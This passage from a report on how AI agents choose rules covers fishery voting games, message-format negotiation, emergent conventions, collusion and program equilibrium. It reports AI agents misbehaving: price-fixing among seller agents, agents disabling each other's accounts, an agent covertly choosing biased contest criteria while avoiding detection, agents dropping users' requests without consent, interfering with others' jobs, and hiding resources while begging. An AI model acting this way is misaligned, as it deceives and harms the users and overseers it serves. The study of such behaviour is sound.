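The only one of those 91 laws to pass removed four of the five agents, including its author. Three of the four voted for it, and the agent it kept voted against it. A comment in the program described the selection as a "fair lottery", but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Nobody had left before then, so all five were tied, and the program kept whichever agent came first in its list. The group finished without starvation. The voters saw only a summary and a list of effects, so they could not directly check whether the selection was fair.

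### Now or later, named or unnamed

Removal laws got more support if they would take effect only in a future crisis. To find out why, Rehm took a law from one of the games and had the models vote on altered versions of it. The law limits catches when stocks are low and removes any agent that can't meet its needs. One version applied immediately, so the preview showed which agent it would remove. Another applied only if the stock fell to 10, so the preview showed no effects. Approval was 8% for the first version and 55% for the second.

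The two versions differ in substance as well as presentation, since the deferred version might never remove anyone. But two-thirds of the voters who saw only the summary of that version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most had not overlooked it. Rehm also showed some voters the complete program instead of the summary, which lowered approval of both versions, to 4% and 35%, but did not close the gap.

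A follow-up experiment separated the effect of timing from that of naming:

| | Removal now | Removal deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not named | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Agent named | 9.3% | 33.0% |

The timing of a removal affected approval more than whether the preview named an agent, and naming mainly affected the vote of the agent named. In previews of deferred removals, naming a peer lowered approval from 56% to 51%, while naming the voter lowered it from 54% to 15%.

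Leaving out the name therefore worked a little like a veil of ignorance, since agents treated their own removal like anyone else's. But the ballot also listed each agent's last catch, so a careful voter could have worked out who was at risk.

Putting off a removal wins votes but can defeat its purpose. If the stock is down to 10, one agent that catches its 7 units leaves 3, which double to 6, so the lake can't keep even that agent alive for long. In the games, all seven groups that first removed someone in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

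### A paragraph at the top of the prompt

In another test, Rehm kept the law the same and varied a short paragraph of instructions at the top of the prompt. The law removed one named agent immediately. The models cast 5,760 votes. The first two columns of figures are averages over all three levels of scarcity.

| Added paragraph | Approved removing a peer | Approved own removal | Approved own removal under fatal scarcity |
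|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Own survival comes first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Under fatal scarcity, voters approved their own removal 2.5% of the time when a paragraph about survival came first, and 91% of the time when an opposite paragraph about duty did. The duty paragraph also praised removal laws and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. The 2.5% figure is probably the better guide for agents that work for separate companies, because an instruction to protect the company's interests would resemble the survival paragraph.

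Even without an added paragraph, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time when the lake could not feed everyone, compared with 4% under abundance and 8% under duress.

The due-process paragraph allowed removal only after a documented violation and a warning. Approval of removing a peer fell more under this paragraph than when the models were told that the peer would die. The models responded strongly to whether a procedure was fair, as people do in the experiments by Bolton and colleagues. Their stated ethical concerns did not predict their votes well, because they reported a concern on more than 90% of ballots under every paragraph, including the paragraphs that raised approval.

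A company that lets its agents make their own rules therefore can't infer much from how the same models voted elsewhere. It would have to test the models with its own instructions, the ballots its agents will see, and a shortage as severe as any they might face.

### A dictator, longer reasoning and a treasury

Rehm also tried three changes to how groups governed themselves under fatal scarcity:

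| Arrangement | Success | Average number alive at the end | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 | 8.7 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 17.4 |
| Single dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 | 11.2 |
| Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 | 9.3 |

The dictator could enact any valid law alone, much like the winner in Frey and Atkisson's model, and the software prevented laws from removing the dictator. All 32 removal laws took effect. However, the improvement over majority vote was not statistically significant (p = .062), and all six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B and Sonnet 4.5. Dictators enacted slightly fewer laws than majorities did, so the result doesn't show how well a more active dictator would have performed.

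Under fatal scarcity, extended reasoning led agents to propose more laws removing members and to pass far more of them. All 11 successful groups survived by removing members. This probably explains their higher Gini coefficient, since an agent removed early catches less in total.

The treasury started with 100 units, which agents could distribute only by passing a law. With it, the same number of groups succeeded, 11, but ten of them kept all five members. Removal laws fell from 23% of proposals to 6%.

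The treasury worked mostly because it removed the reason for the conflict. Five agents need 420 units over 12 rounds. Even if the lake's capacity were 56 from the start, they could catch up to 364, leaving them 56 short. A treasury of 100 covers that gap, so nobody has to leave. The agents only need to agree on how to share. But once the lake has shrunk, it provides 7 units less than the agents need each round. The treasury could cover that shortfall for about 14 rounds, and the game ended after 12. In a longer game, the agents would eventually have faced the same conflict.

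Even so, 29 of the 40 groups with a treasury failed, and five of the eight models never succeeded. One group passed a law that topped up poor agents' accounts without taking the units from the treasury. The software cancelled every such payment because it would have created units from nothing. The test run had not revealed the mistake because no agent was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment.

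All these results come from one kind of resource, with five games per model in each condition. Five of the eight models are smaller or faster versions from their makers' lineups, and stronger models might write better laws. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and agents from different companies might find it harder to agree.

### Other simulated lawmakers

Groups that make their own rules can adapt them when conditions change. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that six agents voted on during play with rules that a search program had found beforehand and that were imposed on the agents. In a public goods game that multiplied contributions by 1.5, the imposed rules did better, scoring 0.470 against 0.380 on an index of productivity, survival and harm. The imposed rules required everyone to contribute all their tokens and to pay to punish anyone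 who didn't. When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, every contribution destroyed value, but the imposed rules still required agents to contribute. The agents' own rules then did better, scoring 0.536 against 0.477.

The agents never proposed that members should pay to punish each other, which fits the reluctance to harm members in Rehm's games. But only ten of the 30 runs, those of the public goods game, offered this kind of punishment, and the agents did propose a 5% penalty for low contributions.

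Milder sanctions, which let the offender stay in the group, may be enough. In the fishery of *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds. When a majority could vote to return an offender's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models.

Every voter in Rehm's fishery had a stake in the result, so the agents had no independent lawmaker. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company that tried to maximise its profit at the expense of three workers, under laws written by a separate legislature. The same language model played all of them. The workers' average welfare score was 58.8 with no legal system and 67.5 with laws that evolved in response to disputes. The researchers then added corruption, with a 70% chance that any ruling or law in the workers' favour would be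 reversed. Workers filed about half as many lawsuits as before, and the company filed five times as many. Each version ran only six times, but the workers' protection clearly depended on the lawmaker's independence.

In other simulations, agents write rules in ordinary language, so the rules' effect is less certain. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents vote on a harvesting norm and then judge for themselves whether others have followed it. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), nobody carries out the rules. Agents earn 10 points if their proposal wins and 5 if it ties. In groups of five copies of the same model, Llama 2 voted for its own proposals 87% of the time, while no model did so more than 44% of the time in mixed groups of ten. The scoring made voting for oneself good for the whole group,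 even though it looks selfish. If all five copies do it, each gets 5 points, whereas a clear winner gets 10 and the others nothing.

The choice of model affects the content of the rules as well as the votes. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), assemblies from six model families drafted 40 constitutions. The constitutions shared a core of provisions, but each family's drafts also had their own political leaning.

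*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences between models when ten agents lived together for 15 days and could pass laws with 70% approval. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived, committed no crimes and added 32 articles to their constitution. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents were all dead within four days, after a wave of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted and also died out. These figures come from one run per group, though repeated runs were broadly similar.

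Even in the orderly Claude group, agents started with identical resources but ended up unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group also had more confirmed deception than any other, including 18 cases in which an agent begged others for credits while hiding its own.

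## Language models agreeing on message formats

Somebody usually loses something under a fishing law, so Rehm's agents often wanted different laws. Agents have less to disagree about when the rule is a message format, which specifies what a message must contain and how to write it. If one agent writes "3/4" for 3 April and the other reads it as 4 March, neither gains from the mistake. Language models can communicate in ordinary sentences without a format, but then a model has to write and interpret every message, which is slow and expensive.

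In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) introduced Agora, a system for getting the benefits of both ordinary language and agreed formats. Agents start in ordinary language and agree on a format once they exchange enough messages to justify the effort.

### From conversation to format

In the first demonstration, one agent manages bookings for guided tours of London and another supplies weather forecasts. They run on different models, Llama 3 405B and GPT-4o. Their dealings develop in stages:

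1. The booking agent asks in English for the forecast on a certain date. The weather agent searches its database and answers in a sentence.
2. As the cost of these conversations mounts, the booking agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable format. It finds none, so it proposes one: a request will contain a date and a location, and a reply will contain the temperature, precipitation and weather condition.
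3. The weather agent accepts and adds the details, such as degrees Celsius, millimetres, and a list of four permitted words for the condition. The booking agent agrees.
4. The agents record the format in a protocol document, a plain-text description that contains everything another agent would need to use it.
5. Each agent writes a routine, an ordinary program that handles its side of the exchange. After that, neither needs its language model to send or read these messages.

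Every later message identifies the format by its hash, a short code computed from the text of the document that defines it. Changing the text changes the code, so an agent that downloads the document can check that it has the right version. The hash also means that no central body has to number the formats. A receiver can reject a format it can't use, and if a routine fails, the agents go back to ordinary language.

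Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost 4.3 cents. A conversation cost 2 cents on average, so the format pays for itself by the third use.

### A network of 100 agents

In the second demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 servers that offered services such as hotel bookings and taxis. The requests cost $7.67 in total with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language. Of the $7.67, 54% went to conversation, 22% to checking whether existing formats suited a task, 17% to writing routines, and 6% to negotiating.

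Formats spread through three shared databases, so agents could use a format that others had negotiated. In one example from Marro and colleagues, an assistant orders food from a restaurant, the restaurant requests a driver from a delivery service, and the delivery service asks a traffic agent whether the roads are clear. The order goes through even though each agent knows only the formats it uses with its immediate neighbours. Some tasks had more than one format, because partly isolated groups sometimes invented similar formats independently. When two agents had different defaults, the sender chose which format to use.

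The researchers programmed each assistant to look for an existing format after three conversations with a server about the same kind of task, and to negotiate a new one after five, so the agents did not decide for themselves when a format was worth having. The demonstration therefore shows that language models can agree on formats and that doing so saves their owners money, but it doesn't test whether self-interested agents would choose to negotiate.

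### What each side gains from agreement

They would have good reason to. Suppose two agents can each use format X or format Y, and a shared format saves each of them 10:

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Two outcomes tie for best, so the game doesn't quite meet the definition of win–win. But each agent does equally well with either format, so a selfish agent that can talk to its partner has no reason to insist on one.

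Now suppose each agent stores its data in its own format, and converting to the other's costs 3 per exchange:

| | B uses A's format | B uses its own format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own format** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's format** | −3, −3 | 7, 10 |

Each agent now prefers its own format, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky. An agent gets 10 if they agree on its own format and 7 if they agree on the other's, so they disagree only about who gets the extra 3. But when agents bargain over who makes the first offer on a price, everything one gains comes from the other. Agora's rule lets the sender choose the format, which gives the sender 10 and the receiver 7. The receiver could reject the format, but would then get nothing. If the sender paid the receiver 1.5, both would end up with 8.5.

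The common interest shrinks as conversion becomes more expensive. If conversion costs 14, the agent that has to convert would lose 4, so it will refuse unless the other pays it at least 4. The other would pay up to 10, so the two are again dividing a fixed sum of 6.

Language models do worse in the second kind of game, where players must match but prefer different outcomes. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model in single rounds without communication. Scores were scaled so that 0 was the players' total in a poor equilibrium and 1 was the best possible total. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the players only had to match, but no more than 0.60 when they also preferred different outcomes. Several small open-weight models scored far below zero when preferences differed. The researchers suggest that copies reason alike, so if one insists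 on its favourite outcome, the other probably does too, and they have nothing to break the tie.

Letting agents talk first doesn't reliably help them coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used the payoffs in the second table, except that both kinds of mismatch gave 0. Over ten rounds, agents running on GPT-4o coordinated better when they could not exchange messages. The results varied by language and had wide margins of error, and newer models may do better. Still, a fixed rule such as "the sender chooses" avoids the problem with almost no downside.

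### How a shared format can be unfair

The first source of unfairness is the cost of creating and adopting a format. In the 100-agent network, each server asked for a negotiation after ten conversations in ordinary language, regardless of which assistants took part. The assistant using the server at that point had to help produce a format that others could then download. A selfish agent would rather wait for another to do this, but if they all wait, they all keep paying for conversations in ordinary language. At a cost of 4.3 cents, however, an agent that uses the server regularly gains by negotiating even if everyone else benefits for free.

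The choice of default matters more, because it determines which agent has to convert messages in every later exchange. In a market where buyers always send the first message, a rule that lets the sender choose the format favours buyers, even though it looks even-handed.

A format can also force one side to reveal information. Suppose the format for the laptop sale has a compulsory field for the buyer's maximum price. An honest buyer would enter $100,000, and the seller could then ask for almost all of it. The choice of format would decide who got most of the $40,000 gain before any bargaining began, so the agents would have opposed interests over the format too. Formats can protect information as well. Marro and colleagues propose that an agent with a private database could write a format for queries, which would let others request records without learning how the database works. Agents can't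 count on the standards themselves for protection. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) examined nine of them in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* and found that privacy safeguards were widely absent.

Finally, agents can get stuck with a format they dislike. Suppose an agent has many partners and the second table applies to each exchange. If the agent is using a format it dislikes, it gains by returning to its preferred format only once more than 35% of its partners use that preferred format. A population could keep a format that every member finds worse, because no agent gains by switching first.

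Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, expect language models to weaken this kind of lock-in, because agents can translate automatically between data formats. If translation takes almost no effort, the second table turns into the first, and it hardly matters whose format is the default. If agents can also read whatever arrives, mismatches no longer cause problems and nobody has to wait for others to switch. They acknowledge that this brings new security risks. Translation also can't undo a disclosure, such as an agent filling in its maximum price.

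### Conventions that nobody negotiates

Agents can also arrive at a shared format without discussing it, much as the populations in Young's models arrive at a standard contract. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two random agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and a record of its last five interactions, but didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

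With three of the four models, the whole population was using a single letter by round 15 (a round is 24 interactions). Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Self-interest was enough to produce agreement, as expected from the first table.

The populations did not choose among the letters evenly, however. In a simpler version with only Q and M, agents with no history picked each about half the time, yet M won far more often:

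| Model | First choices for M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and trace it to how agents react to failure. After one mismatch, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always switched to its partner's letter. After two, it switched to M 85% of the time if its latest partner had chosen M, but in the mirror-image case it switched to Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulate as agents interact, and testing one agent before it has any history would not reveal them.

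The last two columns cover committed agents, which always use the rival letter. They had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn an established convention, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. With Llama 3.1, the convention on Q collapsed without any committed agents. In a more recent test by Bin Tareaf, six committed agents in a population of 24 overturned a convention within 162 interactions.

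Critics have objected that such behaviour could be data leakage, with the models reproducing material from their training. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Simple recall of well-known experiments is unlikely to explain the bias, which also appeared when Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings and rewrote the prompt.

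Larger groups make the bias stronger. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues simulated populations using choice probabilities extracted from four models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Sometimes the chosen word was the one that individual agents had initially been less likely to choose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a convention fixed in advance by a model's training shouldn't count as a norm.

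Nobody is worse off when a group settles on M instead of Q. But if one side had to convert its data, the same kind of bias could determine which side did, without any bargaining. Ashery and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to future work, so it is unknown how much such payoffs would counteract the bias.

Well-connected agents have the most influence over a convention. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents in a network where a few had many more contacts than the rest. Committed agents could overturn a convention with a median share of 35% of the population if they had the fewest contacts, 16% if they were placed at random, and 3% if they had the most contacts. A large marketplace has many contacts, so it might change the default for everyone else by insisting on its own format.

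### How much choice agents have today

Most agents still use formats that people wrote for them. In July 2025, Sander and colleagues chose nine protocols from open-source projects with working code. Two offered a single fixed format, and five let agents pick from predefined formats. Only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol let agents negotiate new ones at run time. Agora was not ready for commercial use. Sander and colleagues warn that negotiation adds cost and delay, so it suits agents that will deal with each other repeatedly.

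The common standards have since become more open to language models agreeing on message formats. In May 2026, Agent2Agent gained a way to add new kinds of data and methods, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) notes that Agora can work as an extension of both Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol. But support for extensions is weaker evidence than actual use. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) relies on Agent2Agent to carry negotiations, but notes that the Agent2Agent specification doesn't define them.

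Research prototypes differ in how much they let the agent decide. *Ahoy*, by Joshi, Singh and Chopra, describes a system in which the user selects a formal protocol and a role, such as the buyer in a purchase, and the language model chooses only among the messages the protocol allows at each point. Agents have more freedom in *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026). Each agent turns a shared written description into its own working code, and agents can revise the protocol themselves. In tests with three models and four protocols, independently written programs reproduced the specified behaviour. When agents revised the protocols, two programs written by the same model still behaved alike.

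## How AI agents' choice of rules differs from people's

Most theories about how fair rules arise are about people, who want things for themselves, reason differently from one another, cannot show others what they will do next, and often have to go on living with those they have wronged. AI agents may lack any or all of these traits.

### Aims that come from a developer and a user

An AI agent's aims come from its training and from the user it serves. A developer can make fairness one of these aims, which should make the agent more likely to choose fair rules. But users add their own instructions, and one paragraph in the prompt greatly changed how Rehm's agents voted. Developers may also lose customers by offering fair agents if users prefer ones that bargain hard.

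In the laptop sale example, the agents have $40,000 of gain to divide. A tough agent insists on $30,000. An accommodating agent asks for half but accepts $10,000. A firm agent asks for half and refuses anything less. The table gives the gain of the agent in each row, in thousands of dollars.

| | Other is tough | Other is accommodating | Other is firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | 0 | 30 | 0 |
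| **Accommodating** | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| **Firm** | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose users can choose only tough or accommodating agents, and switch to whichever earns more. Eventually half the agents are of each type. A quarter of meetings then produce no sale, only a quarter produce an even split, and the average gain is $15,000 instead of $20,000.

Firm agents can prevent this if they are common from the start. A tough agent that enters a market of firm and accommodating agents does better than they do only if more than two-thirds of them are accommodating. But a firm agent that enters the half-tough market earns only $10,000, so it can't repair that market once it has formed. The defaults that developers choose early could therefore matter a lot, and a willingness to refuse bad terms matters more than generosity. This argument assumes that agents know the total gain. Real agents rarely do, so one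 agent's idea of half may look like a tough demand to the other.

Telling an agent to negotiate hard may not work. Some participants in Project Deal did this, and Anthropic found no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. Items that Opus sold to Haiku went for $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when Opus dealt with itself. Users may therefore compete for stronger agents instead of tougher ones, though many would struggle to tell which agent is stronger. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A company that tracks its purchase prices would notice a weaker agent sooner than these volunteers did.

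AI agents and people can also get similar results while pursuing different aims. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o gained about as much as people did. People tended to keep their trades fair, while the agents made concessions to get their offers accepted. Like the accommodating agent in the table, an agent that is fair only because it concedes easily encourages others to exploit it.

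Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested which aims would survive competition. They had one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play games under three sets of instructions. All three told it to maximise its score, but one ruled out deception and exploitation, and another encouraged deception where it would help. The researchers then used replicator dynamics to work out which type of agent would spread. In a game of collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score took over from every starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. Considerate agents can therefore survive competition between users, but they may not.

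### Copies that reason alike

Unlike two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who decide separately, two copies of one model may make the same decision for the same reasons, which can make cooperation the selfish choice. Suppose both purchasing agents plan to send real supplier files, and A considers cheating. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B would make the same switch, A expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 from cheating, which is less than the 3 it gets by being honest. A does better by being honest whenever that chance is above 50%.

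This reasoning is controversial because A's choice doesn't cause B's. It is valid under evidential decision theory, since A's choice is evidence of what B will do. Under causal decision theory it fails, and A should cheat even against an exact copy of itself.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, and never at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff and rarely to the common good, so their cooperation looks self-interested.

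In a symmetric game, exact copies that reason this way choose whichever shared action is best for both, and therefore get equal outcomes. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different roles and instructions even if they run on the same model, so they can't work out how to divide $40,000 just from knowing that they think alike.

The scores are also easy to fake. Several models cooperated just as readily when told that the similarity score came from random coin tosses. When Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from how often the models agreed on moral dilemmas, the players achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with about 2% when the scores came from difficult exam questions.

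Similarity is also less useful in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far players who reason this way can fall short of the best outcome they could reach by all acting alike. With 90% similarity, the shortfall is at most 10% of the range of payoffs for two players and at most 61% for ten. In their experiments, cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than one other player.

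Similarity hurts agents when they need to act differently from one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Giving each copy something different to act on can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight jobs. The average was 5.12 when every agent received the same number in its prompt, and 7.25 when each received a different one. A rule that assigns such numbers at random treats every copy alike but still lets them take different roles.

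The more serious worry is that copies will agree at other people's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Similarity is only part of the explanation, however. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, compared pairs and groups of sellers:

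| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient copies | 36% |
| Five patient copies | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed small models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, four copies of Gemini 72% and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets, and those that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the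 models in them. Requiring sellers to use different models would therefore be an unreliable safeguard.

### Programs that read each other's code

Others can read a program to see exactly what it will do, including how its action depends on theirs, whereas people who promise to cooperate can break their word. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts.

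In the file exchange, each agent could submit a program that sends the real file if the other agent's program is identical to it, and a doctored file otherwise. The table compares this matching program with two simpler ones.

| | B matches | B always sends real | B always sends doctored |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A matches** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A always sends real** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A always sends doctored** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

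If both agents submit the matching program, each gets 3. An agent that submits any other program receives a doctored file and gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by replacing its own program, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. The agents cooperate in a single round, without a contract, a mediator or future dealings. Mutual cheating is also still an equilibrium, as the bottom right cell shows.

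This kind of commitment makes cooperation easier but doesn't make it fair. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, which needs only one round instead of repeated play. Programs can support any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least its threat point, the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. Each program plays its part in a plan if all the programs match, and otherwise punishes the player who submitted a different one.

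The lopsided deal from the monthly file exchange, in which B is always honest and A cheats half the time, is therefore stable in a single round too. The two programs have identical text because each contains the whole plan and looks up which player it is acting for, so identical code doesn't prove that the players are treated equally. In the laptop sale, where both sides get nothing without a deal, programs could support any division of the $40,000.

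The theorem also assumes that the players submit their programs at the same time. If the seller can publish first and cannot change its program afterwards, it can commit to selling only at $99,000, which is again a final offer. Readable code would then favour whoever commits first.

Program equilibrium is hard to use in practice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. More robust programs look for a proof about what the other will do, or simulate it. In one kind of simulation, a program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program. If that probability is 5%, two such programs need about 20 runs on average before one cooperates without starting another run. With three players, each run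 can start two more, so the number of runs can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that, even for two players, simulation also supports fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

Language models may be able to judge code without running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. But such a program is far easier to read than the agent that wrote it, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights and on its user's instructions. A company won't want to publish those instructions if they contain its maximum price.

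People also make conditional commitments, so the difference is one of degree. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts and sellers' promises to match competitors' prices. These promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, and software could make and check them far more easily than people can.

### Resentment, reputation, habit and revolt

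People may refuse an insulting offer out of resentment, even if refusing loses them money. If a seller makes a final offer that leaves the buyer $1,000 of the $40,000, the seller does worse on average than with an even split once about 49% of buyers would refuse. An agent that cares only about money would accept the $1,000, so the seller has no reason to be generous. The lack of resentment therefore makes unfair rules more likely. A user can imitate the effect of resentment by telling the agent to reject anything below half, and the threat is believable if the other side can read the instruction, but the same method works just as well for demanding three-quarters.

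Reputation restrains AI agents less than it restrains people. Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleagues who will remember them. Users can also copy or repurpose an agent at any time, which makes it easy to leave a bad record behind. The best objection is that the companies behind the agents do have reputations and can be sued. Rules that tie each agent to a known owner would restore some of that pressure, although in *CoopEval* reputation promoted cooperation less than contracts, mediators or repeated play did.

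AI agents get their habits from training. People's habits change slowly and vary from person to person, but a developer can change the habits of every copy of an agent at once. This can quickly spread or remove a fair custom.

People can also leave or revolt. The free-riders in the 2006 experiment left for a better option, the group with sanctions, but an agent can leave only if its user allows it to deal elsewhere. Anthropic has seen agents use force, but not in response to unfairness. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and running scripts that killed each other's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos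 5 ended in a truce.

Among people, the threat of revolt can restrain those in power because the people they treat badly are numerous. In this experiment, using force benefited whichever agent locked the others out first. The setting was extreme, since the agents had incompatible goals and wide control over the machines. Still, the result gives no reason to expect conflict between agents to make their rules fairer.

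### Rules that suit the agents but not their users

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents invented a protocol to end their conflict. They held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and agreed that the winner would keep the program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for. All three agents had consented to the contest without giving their users a say.

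Users can also lose when nobody cheats them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of serving users who share a limited resource. Either one agent acts for everyone, or each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. The researchers tested up to five models in 77 scenarios and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the four settings.

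| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for computing jobs | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

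In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents.

Greed doesn't explain most of this. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but could see the message only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the total could improve while individual users were worse off.

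Better procedures closed much of the gap. When the ordering agent had to read all its messages before paying, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues simply reran them. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's rate. The researchers supplied these procedures. The agents could have agreed on procedures by message, but nobody asked them to, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how well agents choose rules.

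The single agent saw every user's request, which gave it an advantage in information as well as coordination, so its results don't show that everyone should share one agent. A buyer and a seller would also have good reason not to trust the same agent with their limits.

### People without an agent

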